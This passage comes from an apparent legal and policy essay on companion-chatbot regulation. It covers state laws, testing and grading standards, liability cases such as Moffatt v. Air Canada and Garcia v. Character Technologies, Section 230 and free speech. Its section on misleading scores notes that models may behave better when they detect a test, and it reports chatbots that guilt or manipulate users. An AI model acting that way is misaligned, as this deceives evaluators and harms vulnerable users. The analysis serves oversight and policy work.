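The New York State Senate's law is the strictest. It covers features that generate a banned output "at any point" during an interaction, and it sets no acceptable failure rate. If New York's children said goodbye to a chatbot a million times a year and one goodbye in 10,000 went wrong, there would be 100 bad replies. If each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million. No test, however large, can show that the failure rate is zero, so an operator can never prove in advance that it complies. Its best argument might be that an isolated bad reply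 is not one of the "design features" the law prohibits.

Under this law, an app's bad reply to an investigator posing as a 13-year-old may show how the app treats children without itself being a violation, because the investigator is an adult. But an operator may offer the listed features only if it has also checked the user's age, so if it never checked, the investigator's real age doesn't matter. The attorney general can also seek a court order against someone who is "about to" break the law, so a failed test could matter even before the product is released.

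Under a "reasonable measures" standard, a bad reply is the beginning of the inquiry. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) has proposed the most detailed account of what reasonable means. Its draft rules would have the state consider whether an operator periodically tested its safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors, whether the safeguards still worked after updates, whether it monitored the service and acted on users' reports, and whether it promptly fixed what it found. The draft lists six behaviours to test for:

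- suggesting that the user is talking to a human;
- claiming to be in a romantic relationship between an adult and a minor;
- encouraging a minor to withdraw from trusted adults, or to put the chatbot before support offline;
- encouraging a minor to keep the conversations secret;
- presenting the chatbot as the child's main or preferred relationship, or as uniquely able to understand them;
- using loneliness, guilt or distress to keep the child talking.

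This list helps settle whether Colorado's statute covers replies such as Grok's "come to me first", which don't pretend that the chatbot needs anything. Under the draft, an operator would have to test for such replies to minors because they put the chatbot ahead of other people.

For sexual content involving minors, Colorado sets a harder standard, requiring "technically feasible" measures. Under the draft, the alternatives an operator should have considered would include substantially altering the product or not releasing it. An operator that decides a safeguard isn't feasible would need records of what it tested and why the alternatives failed.

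The draft doesn't set a minimum number of conversations or an acceptable failure rate. That is sensible while the methods are new, but it leaves a small company unsure whether 50 conversations are enough. A regulator could instead ask operators to state the highest failure rate that their results don't rule out, which would be 6 per cent for an operator that had run 50 conversations without a failure.

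Colorado's draft rules on annual reports are better on numbers. Operators would have to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, the total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that really involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, but not the share of at-risk users who got a referral. If 1,000 users were at risk and the chatbot referred only the 100 most obvious cases, its referrals would be 100 per cent accurate, but it would have missed 900 people. The draft does require operators to explain how they find and measure missed cases, but it lets them choose the measure.

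As Tobey and colleagues describe it, Connecticut's standard depends on whether a chatbot is foreseeably capable of causing a harm, so whether a tester can produce the harm matters much more than how often it happens. Adversarial tests such as DarkBench suit this standard well, although their results overstate how often the harm happens in normal use.

The standard could also discourage testing, because an operator that finds a harmful capability has created evidence against itself. An operator that does not test could still be liable, since a court can ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and published benchmarks make many failures foreseeable to everyone. Courts could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by treating a failure to test at least as severely as a problem that the operator found and fixed.

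Some critics think parts of these laws are untestable. Before Washington's bill passed, Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected that phrases such as "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment" would lead to litigation about tone and intent. It preferred duties a company can test objectively, such as disclosure and a crisis protocol.

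In the study by Singh and colleagues, two model graders applied the same written definition of replies that endorse the chatbot as a substitute for people, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. An operator can hardly be sure it complies with a rule that careful graders apply so differently. But requiring only notices and a crisis protocol would not be enough, because an app could comply fully and still beg a child not to leave. A better solution is to rewrite the vague duties until trained people agree on which replies break them, and to drop any duty on which they still disagree.

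### California's assessments and audits

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 1119 requires operators that allow children to use their companion chatbots to assess the risks to children before offering a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. According to Eichen and Leong, the assessment must cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. Operators must also describe what they have done to reduce the risks.

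It would make more sense to judge whether a modification is substantial by its effect on the chatbot's replies than by the size of the edit. A new persona may take only one paragraph to write, so a company might call it a minor edit, while a complete change of supplier might make little difference to the replies. An operator could run the same few hundred scenarios on the old and new versions, and carry out a full assessment if the results differ noticeably.

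Operators must also undergo independent audits. According to the official summary published by CalMatters (2026), the auditor reports whether the operator has established and followed policies and practices that comply with the law, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. That penalty should discourage auditors from simply signing what they are given. But an auditor can truthfully certify that a company followed its testing policy even if the policy was to run ten short conversations. Auditors will learn much more about children's safety if they rerun a sample of the tests and add some new ones.

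The public will learn little from these audits directly. The attorney general can obtain a report only for cause, and must keep it confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have sent every report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual summary. Confidentiality may make operators more open with their auditors, but without a summary, parents and other regulators can't tell whether companion apps are getting safer.

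### How a good score can mislead

The most obvious weakness of current tests is that they are short. Singh and colleagues ran some of the longest conversations but still expect their results to understate the problem, because documented cases of harm often developed over months of daily use. Testers can simulate those months by loading an invented history into the app's memory before the conversation starts, although the model may respond differently to a summary of a friendship than to the accumulated messages.

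The simulated users may also not represent the people who use the product. INTIMA's categories come from 53 posts on one Reddit forum, all by people who had chosen to write about AI companionship. Singh and colleagues left out minors, partly to keep graders from applying a different standard to them, so their results can't show whether a product is safe for a 13-year-old. A simulated teenager may seem human but still write unlike a real one, using full sentences, stating feelings clearly and never replying "idk" over and over. Young people could help by reviewing the scripts, without having to talk to the product.

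Graders can share the faults of the models they grade. A model trained to be warm may not flag a reply that is too warm, and it may score models from its own family too highly. In DarkBench, the Gemini grader was more lenient than the other two about Gemini models' bias towards their own brand. In CoMPASS, Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and was the main grader, and the two Claude models scored best. The second grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking.

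The two graders nevertheless reached opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 main comparisons between users who applied pressure and users who didn't. Claude gave 52 per cent of replies the lowest score, while GPT-5.2 gave it to only 9 per cent and marked most of the others as neutral. An operator could therefore pick whichever grader gave its system the better result. A regulator could prevent this by giving every operator the same set of replies, already graded by people, and requiring its grader to match the human grades.

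Adding more graders has limited benefit, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) repeated INTIMA's measurements with three model graders, which gave three different ratings in only about 1.6 per cent of cases. That figure leaves out every case in which two graders agreed against the third. Missed failures also weaken the statistics. If a grader catches only 80 per cent of bad replies, 300 conversations with no detected failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.25 per cent, instead of 1.

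A model may also behave better when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Singh and colleagues saw no replies suggesting that the user might be artificial. But a model can detect a test without mentioning it, and a simulated user who becomes more attached on schedule at every turn is not hard to spot. The best check is to compare the test with real use. If a character begs one simulated user in 1,000 to stay but begs one real user in 50, the test is unrealistic, whatever the reason. An operator could make this comparison with a small random sample of real conversations, taken with the users' consent, reading only the chatbot's replies to goodbyes.

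Developers can also train a model on the test itself. Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench to train manipulative patterns out of models. This might well improve the models, but one trained this way could score well on DarkBench's 660 prompts and still manipulate people in ways the prompts don't cover. Regulators should keep some of their scenarios secret and replace them after use, as examination boards do with their questions.

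## Who answers for what the system says

A failed test shows how a chatbot behaves, but not who has to pay for the harm or fix the product. That could be the firm that trained the model, the firm that built the chatbot, the business whose name is on the page, or sometimes the user who wrote the character. In the best-known case, an airline seemed to argue that the chatbot itself was responsible.

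### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt booked at full price and applied for the refund within a week, but didn't get it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon.

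British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees.

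The airline argued that it was not liable for what its representatives, including its chatbot, told customers, though it never quite argued that the chatbot was a person. The argument was odd because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Moffatt did not have to show who built the chatbot or how it worked, which Air Canada never explained. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims decision, but it is hard to imagine one letting a shop deny responsibility for what its parcel chatbot tells customers.

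This claim is harder to apply to a companion app. A man who stays up because the app's character made him feel guilty hasn't relied on a false statement about a fare, and the sleep he lost has no market price.

### Product, service, speech or agent

Lawyers have given chatbots four different legal characters, and each requires a claimant to prove different things.

| The chatbot counts as | What the claimant must prove | Main weakness |
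|---|---|---|
| The company's agent, or part of the company | A careless false statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | Much harm involves no false statement |
| A product | A defective design or missing warning that caused harm | Courts don't usually treat ideas and words as products |
| A service | That the provider owed a duty and took too little care | Companies dispute the duty, especially in cases of suicide |
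| A publisher's speech | That the words belong to an unprotected category, such as incitement | Most harmful replies don't |

Suppose a companion character tells a 14-year-old to keep their conversations secret, and the app never asked the child's age. The character has said nothing false, so Moffatt's claim wouldn't work. In a product claim, the family could argue that the missing age check was a defect, without proving that anyone at the company was careless. In a service claim, they would have to show that the operator took less care than a reasonable operator would have. If a court treats the reply as protected speech, the family would probably lose.

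The family might also lose before seeing any evidence, because a speech defence asks the court to end the case at the opening motions. A claimant who gets past that stage can usually demand system prompts, test results and targets for user engagement.

The EU has settled part of this question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. American courts are still deciding the question case by case.

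The agent theory needs careful wording, because in law an agent is normally a person who acts for somebody else. Courts can reach the same result by treating the chatbot's words as the company's own, as Rivers did.

### What the Garcia court decided

The most important American ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused her son's death.

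On product liability, Conway drew on an earlier Florida case in which a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the company's app, hit somebody. The court there treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not the ideas in it. Conway applied the same distinction. Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from its design, and her examples of alleged design faults were:

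- the app did not confirm users' ages;
- it had no way to report a problem;
- users could not exclude indecent content;
- the developers had programmed characters to use human mannerisms.

Those mannerisms included "Uhm" and an ellipsis that made the character appear to be typing. An "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of what the character says, which blurs the distinction between design and speech. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also regards app design as a form of expression. He has a point about mannerisms, and about affection generally. But the lack of an age check doesn't depend on what the characters say, so the distinction still applies in some cases.

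Conway also held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care. Florida law doesn't normally hold someone responsible for another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son. Conway instead relied on a broader principle, reasoning that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. She dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, partly because their conduct was directed at the boy, not his mother.

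The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, barred every claim because users have a right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together express anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 question about whether any human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide which posts are hateful.

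Conway declined to apply the First Amendment only for now, and both sides have overstated her ruling. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers acted for Garcia, summarised it as meaning that the First Amendment does not apply. Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together, and that she should have asked who was speaking.

### Settlements, states and a bankruptcy

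She never had to decide, because the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a list of cases compiled from court dockets. Garcia formally dropped the case in October, and three other families' suits against the company ended the same month. The terms are not in the docket. By 25 October no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

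State governments have since become the main claimants. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker on 8 January 2026, in what *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes as the first chatbot-harm case by a state. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports the state's argument that human-like design and weak safeguards exposed children to harm, in breach of consumer-protection and privacy law. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that a fuller version of the complaint, unredacted in October, describes characters urging users to starve themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour, but the conversations dated from 2025 and the company had since added safeguards.

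Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use that suit as a model whether or not Florida wins. Eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their suits contain long identical passages. Moen found no ruling in any of the suits against OpenAI by late October.

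Consumer-protection law is useful to a state because it avoids the argument over whether a chatbot is a product or a service. A state also doesn't usually have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, only that the company misled people or treated them unfairly. Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and posed as therapists, and Conway accepted the alleged conduct as deceptive. Goldman objects that these lines were part of the entertainment, not marketing. That seems right for a character playing a dragon queen, but much less so for one claiming to be a licensed therapist, for the same reasons that false credentials are a separate problem.

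A successful claim is worth little if the company can't pay. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) lists the families' lawsuits among the company's troubles. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or licence, with an auction scheduled for 1 December. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case.

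That notice describes a test by consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Under the reasoning in Moffatt's case, the company should answer for that promise as if it had printed it in its privacy policy. But a user who confided in the character wants the conversation kept private, and damages from a bankrupt company are a poor substitute. Legislators could require any buyer to honour such promises, or give users the right to delete their conversations before a sale.

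### Can a state require notices, or ban flattery?

No American court appears to have ruled yet on a companion-chatbot law. The closest decisions concern social media, and they go both ways.

Colorado passed a law requiring social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged the law. A federal judge suspended it because it probably violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). In a later complaint against a Minnesota warning label, NetChoice (2026) argues that freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak, so a state cannot make websites deliver its message. NetChoice filed a similar suit against New York's social media warnings on 13 November (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

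Operators could make the same argument about a notice that says "You are talking to an AI". The best reply is *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that lets a state require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. It is such a fact that a chatbot is software, but the claim that an app damages children's mental health is scientifically disputed, and a required statement that a chatbot has no feelings would raise a philosophical dispute. A notice at the start of a conversation therefore looks fairly safe from legal challenge. Frequent repetition is easier to attack as a burden, particularly for users who have no doubt that they are talking to an AI.

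Restrictions on what a chatbot may say are much more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. New York's S9051B prohibits flattery and personal opinions in replies to minors, so whether a reply is lawful depends on its content. The free-speech organisation FIRE argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output because the developer who designed the system and the user who writes the prompt have rights, not because the machine has rights. AEI, a think tank, relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011. The court protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as companion apps also do.

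Garcia's lawyers had two answers to this kind of argument. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports their claim that a listener's right depends on a human speaker, and that nobody at the company said the words were theirs. They also called the output "probabilistic computations", not speech. This second answer is too broad, because it would let a state forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) makes a similar objection, that the government would gain almost limitless power over what AI may say. Davis+Gilbert's *are ai chatbots protected by the first amendment*, a law firm's note, contrasts Conway's doubts with a Georgia state court's suggestion that chatbot output could be expressive.

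A state could make a more modest defence by accepting that the output is speech and arguing that it may still restrict some of it. Businesses have no right to deceive customers about what they are selling, so a ban on claiming to be human should survive. A ban on opinions probably won't, at least in full. It would stop a chatbot from telling a 16-year-old that the death penalty is wrong, and one of the First Amendment's main purposes is to prevent governments from making rules like that. Flattery falls between the two. A state could more easily defend a rule against false praise that keeps children on an app than a rule against praise in general.

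Lower courts have disagreed about how much regulation the protection of children justifies. Arkansas prohibited social media platforms from using designs and features that they knew could cause harm. According to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025), a federal judge blocked the law in December 2025 because it prohibited too much protected speech. Drafters therefore can't assume that a law will survive because it regulates "features". In June 2026, however, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, whose site Techdirt opposes such laws, attribute that decision to moral panic. They also note that the Supreme Court has approved age checks for pornography sites, which weakens Goldman's earlier argument that the First Amendment rules out mandatory age checks online.

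The narrow rule requiring operators to let users say goodbye and leave is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a ban on emotional appeals, because it mainly governs when the software must stop. An operator could still challenge it because it prohibits the software from saying certain things.

### Whose words are they? Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American internet companies another defence. Under it, the provider of an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so people who object to a Facebook post generally can't sue Facebook. KTLO's *Judge temporarily blocks Arkansas Social Media Liability Law* (2025) reports that NetChoice also used the Act against the Arkansas law.

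An operator can argue that its chatbot's replies come from other people too. The model learned from text others wrote, and users write the prompts and, on Character.AI, many of the characters. On this view, the software only rearranges what people give it, much as a search engine summarizes a web page.

The opposing argument starts from Section 230's definition of a content provider, which includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a user types "I had a bad day", the operator's system writes the reply, following the operator's instructions. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates new text goes beyond what Section 230 protects. His remark was not a ruling, but the statute's wording supports it.

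When a user creates a character, some of what it presents comes from the user and some from the model. If the user labels the character a "licensed therapist", the label is information from another person, and the operator may well be immune for displaying it. But if the character then claims to have trained for six years, the model generated that claim. Garcia alleged that custom characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, and that the user's description is only one influence.

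Section 230 immunity is also hard to combine with the free-speech defence. To claim immunity, a company has to say that the chatbot's words are somebody else's, but its most natural First Amendment argument is that they are its own. The company can avoid this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive speech. AEI notes that a court can then skip the question of who is speaking, and Goldman adds that the company can still deny being a publisher if someone later sues it for defamation.

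Congress could settle the matter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue developers. The simplest amendment would define a company as the provider of the text its system generates, without changing platforms' protection for users' posts.

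### Dividing the duties

Suppose a shop rents its chatbot from a supplier, which rents the model from a third company. Moffatt's case suggests that the customer should be able to sue the shop without having to work out which company was at fault. The shop can then recover what it pays from its supplier if their contract allows it.

The model developer's liability is harder to decide. Google did not run Character.AI, but Conway let claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that the model had begun at Google, that Google's staff had warned about such models, and that Google had supplied computing services tailored to the start-up. Goldman fears that this approach could make any developer strictly liable for harm when its model is used in someone else's chatbot, and that developers would respond by not sharing their models. The ruling doesn't go quite that far, because Garcia also alleged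 that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, which is much more than a developer does when it sells access on standard terms to thousands of customers.

The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* summarises legal scholar Noam Kolt's proposal to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users according to their ability to prevent and remedy harm. Any such scheme is hard to apply to a user who builds their own companion.

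Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, studied these users. They read the code of twelve openly available projects, including four companion systems and four assistants built in much the same way. They also interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified companions using general-purpose models. Nine described their companions as romantic partners, and six had never programmed before.

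The companion systems and the assistants both had memory, timers that wake the model, and the ability to message the user first. The assistants mostly used these features to keep tasks going. The companion systems more often stored the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, wrote accounts of what the character had done while the user was away, and sent messages for no reason other than the relationship.

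The systems also differed in how they handled a refusal. Suppose a woman tells her companion not to write to her tonight. If code enforces the limit, the timer that starts the model stays off until morning. If only a prompt does, the refusal may be stored in the companion's memory as an event in the relationship, and the next time the timer starts the model, it may write to comfort her. Feng and colleagues stress that she couldn't tell from the conversation which kind of system she had. They read the code without running it, so they can't say how often limits fail.

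The women understood how the system worked and still felt that their companions made choices. They had set the timer that activated the model, but the model's output determined what it did next. Some of the women added firm restrictions only after something had gone wrong.

A woman who builds her own companion chatbot is both its operator and the person the law is meant to protect. Fining her for failing to remind herself that it isn't human would be absurd. But if duties fall only on operators, nobody else owes her any. The fairest way to divide the duties is to assign them to whoever controls each part of the system.

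| Who | What they control | What the law could reasonably ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and how the model responds under any persona | Honest answers about being AI, a response to suicidal statements, and published test results |
| Operator | Persona, memory, notifications, age checks | Notices, a crisis protocol, testing and repairs |
| Author of shared companion software | Default settings and code | Limits that code enforces, and a plain account of what the software stores |
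| User who configures a companion | Their own prompts and timers | Nothing for their own use; an operator's duties if they offer it to others |

The last row matters if, for example, a father installs his home-made companion chatbot on his daughter's tablet. He then becomes an operator, although a court should expect less of him than of a company.

Free software developers are the most doubtful candidates for responsibility. Many are volunteers, and heavy duties might stop them from publishing. But turning a refusal into a setting that code enforces takes little work, and Feng and colleagues argue that accountability should include whether users can inspect, change and enforce such settings. Model developers can't see inside a home-made companion either, but they decide how the model behaves when somebody gives it a name and a past. Tests of disclosure under personas suggest that they still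 have a lot of work to do.

### A duty that doesn't depend on a list

A list of prohibited behaviours always lags behind the product. Washington's list, for example, may not cover the curiosity hook. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) proposes an open-ended duty of care for companies that offer companion chatbots.

They compared Australia's online safety code, the New York and California laws and OpenAI's own policies, and sorted the measures into three types: "locks and blocks" such as age checks and content filters, measures against unhealthy relationships, and accountability. They found Australia strong on blocking and accountability but weaker on preventing unhealthy relationships. In their view, OpenAI led the world in that area but offered little accountability or transparency. They would combine all three types and add the general duty, because they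 think the underlying problem is the power companies gain over people by controlling something those people are attached to.

An open duty would cover the curiosity hook, and whatever replaces it, without a new statute. It is also less novel than it sounds, since Conway found a general duty in ordinary Florida negligence law. According to the Regulatory Review's summary, the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero proposes that judges reach a similar result through product liability, so that users could sue over defective designs and missing warnings.

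An operator can't know in advance what such a duty requires. Fraser and colleagues want it to demand "empathy and responsiveness" from companies. A regulator can check responsiveness by looking at how a company handled complaints, but empathy is much harder to audit.

A duty of care also may not remedy a company's power over its users, because the company can take every reasonable care and still decide alone whether someone's companion chatbot continues to exist.

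Open duties face legal challenges too. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that NetChoice has challenged a Vermont law, due to take effect at the start of 2027, that imposes a duty of care based on how a site's design and use of data affect minors. NetChoice complains that the law requires "proportionate" age checks without defining them or offering a safe harbour (steps that would protect a company from liability). A drafter could meet much of that objection by combining the list with the duty. An operator that had tested for the listed behaviours and fixed what it found would be presumed careful, unless it knew of another serious harm and ignored it.

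### Borrowing from family law

Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, starts from the user's experience. A companion feels nothing, but its user is attached to it and therefore vulnerable, which is the situation family law exists to deal with. Huntington argues that the law has long supported good close relationships and intervened in abusive or neglectful ones, although people often assume it stays out of them.

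The law often has to correct an imbalance of power, here between the user and the company. Mental health professionals need expertise and a licence whatever their client's age, so a chatbot sold as therapy should face some comparable check. Huntington also expects rules for minors to meet less resistance than rules for adults, and expects the states, rather than Congress, to act. Most of the laws passed since fit that prediction.

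The comparison with family law has limits, because family law mostly deals with two people who can both leave, make promises and appear before a judge. The user of a companion app feels affection for a character, but a company the user may never think about controls that character. Because nobody can order the character to treat the user better, any order would have to require the company to change the product.

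But family law deals well with how relationships end, which safety rules neglect. Advance notice and copies of conversations, which might have helped Replika's users, would be modest equivalents of the rules on separation, as would giving users a say in who gets their conversations when the company is sold.

### Should the chatbot answer for itself?

Some people would make AI systems legal persons. The law already treats companies as persons, though they have no minds, so that they can own property, sign contracts and be sued. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually have a similar status, so that they could be held liable for damage when no human was clearly at fault. If an AI system had its own insurance fund, victims could claim from it without a long argument over whether the developer, operator or user had caused the harm.

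The fund is the useful part of this idea, and it doesn't require legal personality. A legislator can make operators insure themselves, as drivers must. Legal personality would also give companies an obvious way to escape liability. An operator could assign its liabilities to a chatbot with no assets, and a fine would not deter the chatbot. If a future system had interests of its own, there might be a separate argument for giving it rights, but that would not excuse the company that runs it.

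Current law does not support the idea that a chatbot can answer for what it says. Conway wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and has no protection under the Bill of Rights. Goldman called this a straw man because nobody had argued otherwise. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny legal personality to AI. Rivers rejected in one paragraph the suggestion that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for its own actions.
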